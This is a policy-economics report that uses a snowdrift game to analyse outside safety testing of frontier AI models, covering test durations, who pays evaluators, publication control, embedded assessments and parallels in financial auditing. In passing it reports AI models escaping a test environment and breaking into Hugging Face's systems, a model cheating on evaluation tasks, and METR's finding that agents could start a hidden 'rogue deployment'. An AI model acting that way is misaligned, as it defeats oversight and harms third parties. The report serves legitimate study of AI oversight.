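The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report varied just as much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive other internal data and was part of a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

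A completed test may also not settle the main question. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate how long a software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and warned readers not to see the evaluation as formal oversight.

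Most of the recorded checks are tests rather than audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Only Anthropic appears repeatedly among the cases where outsiders checked a company's written safety claims against internal information.

### Days and weeks of testing

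The time evaluators are given is a rough measure of how much a company contributes when it does contribute. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The next table adds METR's figures for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) also tested in September.

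| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
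| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. None of the tests in the table lasted that long, although METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The shortest test, of Claude Opus 4.6, took 15% of the recommended minimum. Apollo Research also had access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

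Companies have reported longer periods for evaluators they didn't name. In the 2025 survey, Google's longest period of continuous access was between three and five weeks, and xAI's was more than five. Google's fell to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Miclchen includes only tests with a published duration, so the table may not represent the whole industry.

Frequent releases make long tests harder. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of 28 recent models, includes seven that Anthropic released between April and September 2026. Testing them one after another for 20 business days each would take 28 weeks, two weeks longer than that six-month period, so some of the tests would have to overlap. The number of models tested can therefore rise while each one gets less testing.

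### One hiring rate fits any theory

Suppose the eight developers in the 2025 index were playing the full-cost game and each hired an outside evaluator with probability 5/8. Each would break even only if the cost-benefit ratio equalled the chance that none of the other seven hired:

*c*/*b* = (1 − 0.625)^7 ≈ 0.001.

A $1 million audit would then have to be worth about $960 million to each company, including those that never paid for one. If companies that hired auditors at the same time split the cost of one audit, the ratio would be about 0.005 and the audit would have to be worth about $190 million to each.

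The next table repeats the full-cost calculation for other ways of counting.

| What counts as a check | Companies | Contribution rate *p* | Implied *c*/*b* | Required value of a $1 million audit to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outside test, 2025 | 5 of 8 | 63% | 0.001 | $960 million |
| Test by a named outsider, 2025 | 3 of 8 | 38% | 0.037 | $27 million |
| Any outside test, 2026 | 4 of 9 | 44% | 0.009 | $110 million |
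| Test by a private evaluator, 2026 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 0.039 | $26 million |
| Independent review of the developer's own tests, 2026 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 1 or more | $1 million or less |

Every row fits the mixed equilibrium, but any rate below 100% would, so the fit is no evidence for the theory. For the theory to explain the change between the two years' counts of any outside test, the cost of audits relative to their benefit would have to have risen almost ninefold in eight months. A simpler explanation is that Meta started reporting tests, xAI and Z.ai stopped, and the institute added Mistral.

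The small sample makes the cost-benefit ratio even less certain. With five of eight companies contributing, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the contribution rate runs from 24% to 91%, which corresponds to ratios from 0.14 down to about 0.00000003.

The data can at least rule out some values of *c*/*b*. At the 0.4 used in the earlier examples, each of eight companies would hire an auditor 12% of the time, and five or more would do so in the same round only about once in 900 rounds. Either audits cost far less than 40% of their shared benefit, or companies have other reasons to let outsiders test their models, such as a private gain.

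The prediction about gaps is no more useful. If each of eight companies hires 63% of the time, all eight fail to hire in only about one round in 2,600. The mixed equilibrium therefore predicts the finding of at least one tested flagship in each of the two years, but so does almost any other theory in which companies sometimes hire.

### Do the same companies keep testing?

It is harder to adjust the model after the fact to match patterns over time. If a company made a new random choice for each release, with a 63% chance of outside testing, outsiders would test all of five consecutive releases about 10% of the time and none of them about 0.7% of the time.

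Eight companies appear in both years of the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had outside tests both times, DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either time, and Meta, xAI and Z.ai changed. Chance could easily produce this apparently stable division between testers and non-testers. Five of the eight had outside tests in 2025 and four in 2026. If both groups were chosen at random, they would have three or more companies in common half the time. If xAI's later model did have outside testers, the overlap would be four, and chance would still produce one at least that large 29% of the time.

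Longer records exist for OpenAI and Anthropic. Miclchen's timeline, METR's pages and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) together document outside testing for ten OpenAI launches:

- GPT-4 and GPT-4o
- o1-preview, and o3 with o4-mini
- GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol
- GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic has nine such releases, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) reported on in November. If each release had a 63% chance of being tested, ten tests in a row would happen 0.9% of the time and nine in a row 1.5% of the time.

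These runs come from lists of tests, which leave out models that nobody tested. The Free Systems catalogue selects models whether or not they were tested, so it gives a fairer denominator. It has nine OpenAI models from April 2025 to September 2026. The sources for the run of ten document outside tests of five of them, but have no entry for GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4.

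OpenAI's rate was between 56%, if outsiders tested none of those four, and 100%, if they tested all of them. The lower figure is close to the 63% in the index and would make OpenAI's longest run three. Anthropic's rate is more uncertain. The sources document tests of only two of the seven models in the catalogue, so it could be between 29% and 100%.

The audit rate also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described one new model in October 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two more a month later. These could count as three new models, two publications or updates to one model family. A company that commissions a thorough test of its first model and none of its updates would have a low rate if every model counts as a release, but a perfect rate if the whole family counts as one.

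No developer is documented as skipping outside tests for five releases in a row. DeepSeek and Alibaba each have two flagships without a reported test. Any given company would have such a record 14% of the time by chance, and at least two of eight companies would have one 31% of the time. Evaluators may also have tested these models without a public report, particularly where companies have no duty to disclose tests.

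The sequences are consistent with independent randomisation but make a strict pure equilibrium unlikely, because several companies had their models tested in each period rather than a single regular volunteer. A rota is unlikely for the same reason, since it would have produced one tested company at a time.

### Crowded models and empty ones

A stronger test of the snowdrift game is whether companies use outside testers less when they can rely on rivals' audits. OpenAI has let outsiders test its models since GPT-4 in 2023, and many of the results are public. Google and Meta could have relied on those audits if one company's audit served the whole industry, but Google kept using outside testers, and Meta went from no reported testers for Llama 4 to eight for Muse Spark.

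One would expect this if each audit mainly benefits the company whose model it covers. New laws or public pressure might also have pushed several companies towards testing at the same time. Neither explanation requires audits to be strategic substitutes, whereas the snowdrift game does.

The distribution of evaluators also looks unlike a search for one sufficient contribution. In the 2025 index, nine organisations tested GPT-5 while three other flagships had no reported testers:

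- SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo Research
- Gray Swan and FAR.AI
- the US and UK government institutes
- Microsoft's AI Red Team

Miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not an independent third party, which leaves eight independent organisations.

Specialisation explains some of the crowding. Apollo looked for deception, and METR studied whether the model could automate AI research or operate beyond human control. But five testers worked on biological risks or safeguards against biological misuse, and three on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the basic game, eight of the nine contributions would have been wasted. OpenAI presumably thought the additional tests were worth having, either because they covered different weaknesses or because they made its safety claims more convincing.

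The 2026 index shows the same concentration, but across more companies. It lists 17 pairings of a testing organisation with a model, all involving models from OpenAI, Meta, Google or Anthropic. If the 17 tests had been spread at random over the nine flagships, only about one would have had no tester, but five had none. Apollo tested three of the other four models, and SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute each tested two.

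Evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model before release, so they can't simply switch to the neglected models. They have more freedom after release. METR's three evaluations without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, the two developers with no reported outside tests in either year of the index.

A separate dataset suggests that after a model's release, outsiders also fill gaps in the topics its developer covered. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares 186 reports that developers published with their models with 183 evaluation sources from after release. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of environmental impact and bias had declined over time. Academics, non-profits and other independent organisations covered social impacts more broadly and rigorously. Most of this work needs no invitation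 from a developer, so it is weak evidence of how often companies hire auditors.

### Do the companies with most at stake test more?

Players in the laboratory experiments usually contributed more when they had more to gain, contrary to the mixed equilibrium. The AI record looks more like the experiments than the equilibrium, although nobody has measured *c* or *b* for any developer.

A company's position in the industry roughly indicates its stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build many of the most capable models, so they attract much of the public's concern about AI. They are also the three companies with reported outside tests in both years of the index. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no reported tests.

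Published commitments are another indication, since a company that promises more about safety has more to lose if people stop believing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, against a median of 18%. It also accounts for 11 of the 16 single-company items in METR's recent work.

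This comparison has weaknesses. The scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do. The same concern about safety could also lead a company both to write detailed policies and to invite auditors. METR is only one evaluator, and its existing relationship with Anthropic may make another review easier to arrange.

Lower costs for the leading developers wouldn't make the mixed equilibrium fit the release records, however. Many of the best-known evaluators are in the United States and Britain, so DeepSeek and Alibaba may find outside tests harder to arrange than OpenAI does. If all the companies were randomising, a higher cost should make DeepSeek and Alibaba hire evaluators more often, as should a smaller benefit.

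The equilibrium could still hold if an audit costs DeepSeek and Alibaba more than it is worth to them. They would then never hire an auditor, leaving six players in 2025. But five of those six had outside tests, and hiring at that rate is an equilibrium only if a $1 million audit is worth nearly $8 billion to each of the six.

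## Contracts and reports: who pays, who grants access and what findings lead to

The cost-benefit ratios calculated from the release records assumed that an audit costs a developer about $1 million, but METR, which tested many of the models in those records, charges developers nothing. Funding statements, contracts and published findings show what the cost *c* and the benefit *b* consist of, but not how large they are. Calculations without a named source were made for this report.

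### Evaluators that send no bill

According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the non-profit accepts no compensation for evaluating models. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

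Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. METR calls the quantity significant and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore make the rest of METR's work more expensive by withdrawing the free tokens, even though it has never paid METR a fee.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the results. OpenAI doesn't give the amounts or name the assessors who accept.

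Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's annual funding at £66 million and note that its American counterpart has substantially less.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to an evaluator and its funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 for everyone else. Some outside evaluators had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments recurred as funders more often than chance would produce. Still, several kinds of funder contribute, so the field doesn't have the single dominant donor of Varian's model.

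When a developer accepts a free evaluation, someone else pays the evaluator, so the developer hasn't hired an auditor in the ordinary sense. Accepting still counts as a contribution in the game if it costs the developer something, but *c* then covers only the developer's own burden. Suppose an audit costs 0.4*b*, half for the evaluator's work and half for the developer's trouble. If donors pay the evaluator, the developer's cost-benefit ratio falls to 0.2. With six companies, the contribution rate then rises to 28%, as it did with a private gain worth half the cost. Donors can make audits more common this way, but the companies would still face a volunteer's dilemma over who undergoes one.

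### Staff time, secrets and bad news

According to GovAI, an embedded assessment takes up staff time at the host company, which may slow or displace other work. It also says that evaluators on the premises are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or get it into legal trouble. The staff time and the exposure of trade secrets count toward *c*, and the improprieties count toward *L*, the expected loss from bad findings.

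No developer seems to have published how many hours its employees spend on outside evaluations, so a large part of *c* remains undocumented.

Some of these costs should fall with practice. GovAI suggests that companies use contract templates, appoint someone to coordinate the review and keep evaluators away from unrelated work. A company that has made these arrangements can reuse them for the next assessment. The lower costs may be one reason Anthropic, which appears most often in METR's recent work, keeps inviting METR back. The mixed equilibrium instead predicts that the company with the lowest costs hires auditors least often.

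Evaluators also have to work to keep information secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

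### Nobody else can order an audit

In the snowdrift story, either driver can start shovelling without permission. Evaluators, however, need data, logs and model access that frontier companies hold, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The companies therefore largely decide what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns.

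Brundage and colleagues describe the usual contract as bespoke and confidential. Developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The technical conditions can be just as restrictive. Evaluators have had to work under very low query limits. Developers have updated models in the middle of a test, invalidating earlier results, and have switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded.

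The developer also chooses which version of the model assessors receive. By default, OpenAI gives them models it intends to release. It provides deeper access when the evaluation requires it, for example to a version that answers harmful requests.

Publication is the most contentious term. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require an assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing research from the work. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't restrict refusals to those two grounds. The company has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular.

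Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) made the dispute public in October, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). GovAI would allow such a right if it is narrow and the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the redacted passages matter to the conclusions.

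Developers' control over publication reduces *L*, but it also makes a favourable report less convincing. In the six-company example, an *L* of 0.2*b* lowers the contribution rate from 17% to 10%. If developers could suppress every embarrassing finding, the rate would return to 17%. But if readers then valued the report a third less, *c*/*b* would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and the rate would fall back to 10%, so the companies would gain nothing from their veto and the public would get a worse report.

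Even governments can't count on getting access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, reports that US officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. A confidential government review might still make a model safer, but customers and rival developers can't learn from it.

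Business customers are in an even weaker position. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies using other developers' models need to test those models in their own setting but rarely have the information to do so.

METR charges nothing for its evaluations, but in the year to November 2026 it published work based on non-public information from only four developers. METR's limited staff is presumably part of the reason, but the small number suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The model in which outsiders pay and the developer may refuse therefore seems closer to the AI market than one in which any beneficiary can buy an audit.

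### Days and weeks inside the companies

Embedded assessments have given evaluators the most access so far, but the early ones were small. The table covers those at Anthropic and OpenAI whose length or staffing is public, plus a three-week review at OpenAI that METR reported in October.

| When | Company | Evaluators | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | One METR employee | Three weeks | Covered only some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents |
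| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | No queries to the model involved; no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
| Reported October 2026 | OpenAI | One METR and one Redwood Research employee | Three weeks | Covered one internal monitoring system |
| From October 2026 | Anthropic | Six METR employees | Ongoing | Anthropic can require some redactions |

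The summer assessment at OpenAI followed an incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had too few people to review all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

GovAI treats the March assessment as a pilot and the summer one as a targeted investigation. It wants continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. One person working for three weeks provides only 3 person-weeks, while the six people now at Anthropic would provide 78 in a quarter if they all worked there full time.

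Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of four embedded assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's pledge to host embedded evaluators. In a snowdrift game, that pledge should have made OpenAI less inclined to host its own. Instead, it seems to have made OpenAI more inclined, which suggests that audits are strategic complements. But this is only one case, and the Hugging Face incident had already put OpenAI under pressure.

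The incident also matters for the equilibrium. A company that invites investigators after something goes wrong does so because its *b* or its private gain has risen, not at random. An estimate that treats every round alike won't account for this.

### What companies do with the findings

An audit can help outsiders by leading a developer to fix a problem. It can also show them how far to trust a model, even if nobody fixes the problem. The value of the audit, *b*, is an assumption of the game.

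In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues tested whether companies act on what evaluators find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings from empirical work. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer and a problem that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' published safety frameworks. The researchers had defined criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

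For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it. The researchers documented some policy uptake for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

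Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems that have no recorded response. The Belfer Center study can't count a fix that a company kept quiet, or one that it announced without mentioning the evaluator. The true response rate depends on how often companies document their fixes. If they document half of them, the 25 recorded responses imply about 50 real ones, or 28% of the 179 findings. If they document only one in seven, the same 25 would mean they had dealt with all 179.

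The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters in the six-company game. It assumes that half of an audit's benefit comes from fixes and half from information, and that *c*/*b* would be 0.4 if companies fixed everything.

| Share of fixes that companies document | Findings they act on | *c*/*b* | Contribution rate | Provision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 0.70 | 7% | 35% |
| Half | 28% | 0.63 | 9% | 43% |
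| A quarter | 56% | 0.51 | 13% | 55% |
| One in seven | 100% | 0.40 | 17% | 67% |

If all the benefit came from fixes and companies acted on only 14% of findings, *c* would exceed *b* and nobody would hire an auditor.

It seems unlikely that companies generally hide six fixes out of seven. They do have reasons to keep fixes quiet, since describing a new safeguard may help people get around it, and admitting that a product was dangerous could help someone suing the company. But when a problem is already public, a company that has fixed it usually gains by saying so. After outsiders reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others.

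Some responses also fall outside the definition. The gpt-oss reviewers changed how OpenAI estimated the worst that someone could do with the model, but not the model itself. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which would give readers a better argument but wouldn't add a safeguard.

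The sample is a more serious problem for applying the 86% to hired auditors. It includes work by academics and others whom no developer invited, and companies may pay more attention to evaluators they chose themselves. If a company fixes a problem before the evaluator publishes, the finding may never appear in a report. The study also came out in November 2026, when companies had had only a few months to respond to findings from that summer.

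The shared benefit is probably smaller than in the snowdrift game. If the mixed equilibrium predicts a contribution rate of 7% to 17% and the observed rate in 2026 was 44%, companies are probably inviting evaluators for some reason other than the shared benefit. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. An evaluator who has seen that information can vouch for the company, which is a private benefit even if the evaluator finds nothing that needs fixing.

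An audit can also benefit outsiders without leading to a fix. In its joint report on four companies, METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Developers that took no part can use this finding to check their own agents, so the report is perhaps the best example of an AI assessment that works like the cleared road in the snowdrift game.

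### A shortage of shovels

The few hundred people who evaluate frontier models full time can't staff every possible audit. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, and six METR employees are now working at Anthropic. If each of the nine developers in the 2026 index wanted a team of six, they would need 54 people.

Donations can't quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators, and many frontier AI experts, the obvious recruits, have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let others with shares take part if they disclose them, because excluding all shareholders could leave too few people.

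Geography further limits the choice of evaluators. All eight organisations that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 are in the United States or Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) covers Africa, where project grants have paid for some high-quality evaluations but not for permanent teams with their own computing power. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. An evaluator that has to win a new grant for each project can't easily follow a model through its updates.

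Auditors are scarce, so a developer that hires them leaves fewer for others. The snowdrift game doesn't include this effect, since a driver who shovels doesn't take away the other driver's shovel. If six of METR's employees are busy with Anthropic, they aren't available to Mistral. A developer without an auditor may therefore have been unable to find one, which looks the same as free-riding in a list of tested models.

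Evaluators also choose their clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators give priority to systems that seem risky and to assessments that can teach them something new, such as how to use a new kind of access. Both priorities favour the leading developers. The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are tested most may therefore reflect evaluators' interests as much as the companies' stakes.

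### Should the audited company pay?

Developers have far more money than charities, so letting them pay for audits is the quickest way to expand the field. Kalkar and colleagues also think it is fair, since the companies create the risks and profit from the products. They cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that people who do something risky know more about the danger than outsiders, but may invest too little in understanding or reducing it. OpenAI defends paying evaluators by saying that they need stable funding. Private auditors can also offer salaries that government agencies often can't match.

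The objection to having the audited company pay is that it also chooses the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and may be lenient without realizing it. A company that expects a bad report can choose a different auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "rubber stamping", as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis.

Even if a rule stops payment from depending on an audit's results, the next contract still might depend on them. One safeguard is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but frontier AI may have too few companies for that. An auditor working only in frontier AI would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and at least eleven to stay below 10%.

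A free evaluation may be more independent than a paid one, but it still depends on the company's goodwill. Because METR refuses payment, it doesn't risk losing a fee if it criticises a developer, though it could lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think the risk of losing access puts implicit pressure on evaluators, whoever pays them.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money:

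- insurers
- pools run by regulators
- business customers in high-risk or regulated sectors
- levies on the whole industry

Brundage and colleagues see particular merit in payment by regulators and by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurers would presumably be less interested in catastrophes too large for them to cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

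Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund, with fees that depend on the expected workload. An independent administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it in stages as the work progressed. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose its replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Evaluators would get no bonus for finding more faults, unlike the auditors in Bova et al.'s bounty scheme.

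In the game, a compulsory fund removes the auditor's fee from a company's decision, because the company would have to pay even if it refused an audit. Staff time, secrecy and the risk of bad news would still be reasons to refuse. A fund without a right of access could therefore have plenty of money but few companies that agree to be audited.

Another weakness of a voluntary fund is that it would depend on companies to keep paying into it. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money.

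In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year towards alternatives to audits paid for by the audited company. That November, Kalkar and colleagues still described a market in which frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations.

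## Other audit markets where one inspection can serve many

Investors, clothing brands and government departments have relied on outside inspectors for much longer than AI companies have. In each of these markets, several parties can use the same inspection, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay. If the parties had settled into the mixed equilibrium, each would have hired an inspector in some rounds and not in others, and there would regularly have been rounds when nobody did.

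### Company accounts before 1934

Anyone who owns or might buy a company's shares can use an audit of its accounts. By 1930, about 10 million people owned shares in listed US companies, and few of them had reason to pay for an audit on their own. Federal law didn't require most listed companies to hire auditors until 1934, when Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Most US public companies were hiring auditors before the SEC required it. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to search the annual reports of 1,528 US public companies for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an auditor in 1900, but the share rose steadily to about 80% in 1933. The SEC's requirement then added 8 percentage points at most. Fritz, a curator for the SEC Historical Society, recounts that while the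 Senate was considering the new laws, accountants testified that almost all companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent auditors.

Some of these audits were not strictly voluntary. In April 1932, the New York exchange, where 56% of the sample traded, began asking companies that listed there to commit to annual audits. But audit rates had already been rising for three decades.

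These rates are far too high for a game in which one company's audit reassures investors about all the others. By a new calculation, in the full-cost game with 100 companies, even the 30% rate of 1900 would be an equilibrium only if an audit costing one dollar were worth about $2 quadrillion to every company. Audits must therefore have mainly benefited the companies that bought them. Managers have a private reason to hire an auditor, because raising money is harder when they can't convince investors that their accounts are honest.

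Paying the auditor from company funds also solves the free rider problem among the shareholders who read the report. Each shareholder bears part of the cost in proportion to the shares they own, so nobody has to volunteer to pay for the audit. However, being paid by the company it audits may bias the auditor.

The companies that never hired auditors don't look much like free-riders. Bourveau and colleagues found that their shares were harder to trade than those of other companies, whereas the shares of companies relying on investors' general trust in audited accounts should trade easily. The companies were also larger, more profitable and more likely to pay dividends, which suggests that their investors cared more about steady income than about reselling quickly. Some may have had other inspectors, because federal examiners had been checking railroads since 1906.

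Bourveau and colleagues caution that the audits the SEC forced on some large companies might have raised confidence in the whole market. They found no significant change in the newly audited companies' market value or ease of trading, compared with companies that already had auditors, but a benefit that both groups shared equally would not show up in this comparison. However, trends were similar in the over-the-counter market, which the SEC's rule didn't cover, so a large effect confined to the regulated exchanges seems unlikely.

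Audit rates also rose after corporate scandals, and companies without auditors began hiring them at a somewhat higher rate from 1929, the year of the stock market crash. An audit is presumably worth more to a company when investors are nervous. OpenAI similarly invited investigators after its models broke into Hugging Face.

A high hiring rate didn't mean the audits were good. Sriram's *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* describes two decades of complaints that audited accounts were too unreliable to guide investors. Managers could choose among several ways of valuing the same assets, change methods without telling anyone, and count on their auditors' support.

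Bourveau and colleagues found that companies did at least tend to choose auditors who had many clients and depended little on any one of them, which made it easier for those auditors to disagree with a client. Companies also favoured auditors who were nearby or specialised in their industry. The sample includes 124 auditors, and the largest, Price Waterhouse, did 23% of the audits in 1927. Frontier AI has too few developers for an auditor to become this independent of its clients.

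The auditors also became more careful about what they promised. In 1931, New York's highest court held in *Ultramares v. Touche* that outsiders who relied on an audit could sue the auditor for gross negligence as well as fraud. In response, leading auditors stopped certifying that a company's financial position was as stated and began giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted rules. AI auditors who faced similar lawsuits might also stop saying that a model is safe and say only that its developer followed a procedure.

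### Bond ratings and the photocopier

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. John Moody began publishing ratings in 1909, and for about 60 years rating agencies earned most of their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

The usual explanation for the switch is free-riding. According to Financial History (2015), cheap photocopying allowed investors who hadn't bought an agency's books to get the ratings from those who had. Suppose an agency spends $20,000 rating a bond and sells the result to 500 investors for $50 each, making a profit of $5,000. If 150 of those investors copy the rating instead, the agency loses $2,500 and has no reason to rate the next bond. An issuer that expects the rating to save it more than $20,000 in interest will pay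 for it no matter how many investors copy it.

Cole and Cooley (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*. They find that charging investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free-riding, but otherwise leads to too few ratings.

*How do the rating agencies earn their living?*, an unsigned question-and-answer page, says there is no definitive answer and suggests two explanations besides photocopying. The agencies may have realised that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions. The unexpected bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad also rattled the bond market and may have made issuers keener to prove that they were sound.

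Timing helps a little to choose between these explanations. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, describe a 1936 rule that limited banks to bonds with good ratings in "recognized rating manuals". Issuers had therefore needed ratings for more than 30 years before Moody's charged for them, so this need alone can't explain why the switch came in 1970. The SEC's better-known rule on ratings dates from 1975, after both agencies had switched. Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, and fast photocopiers became common at about the same time, so the timing fits both explanations. Separating them would require figures on how many investors copied ratings and how many subscriptions the agencies lost.

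The agencies grew after issuers began to pay. Moody's never had more than four employees between 1920 and 1935. By 1995, it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800. This growth is consistent with free-riding having held back the supply of ratings, but the bond market had also grown, and more regulations required investors to consult ratings.

The earlier market doesn't look like a simple snowdrift game either. Around 1970, Moody's and S&P both rated 60% of bonds by value, Moody's alone rated 35%, and S&P alone rated 5%. If one rating had been enough for everyone, the second rating on that 60% would have been a waste. Investors apparently valued a second opinion, as OpenAI seems to have done when it used nine outside testers for GPT-5.

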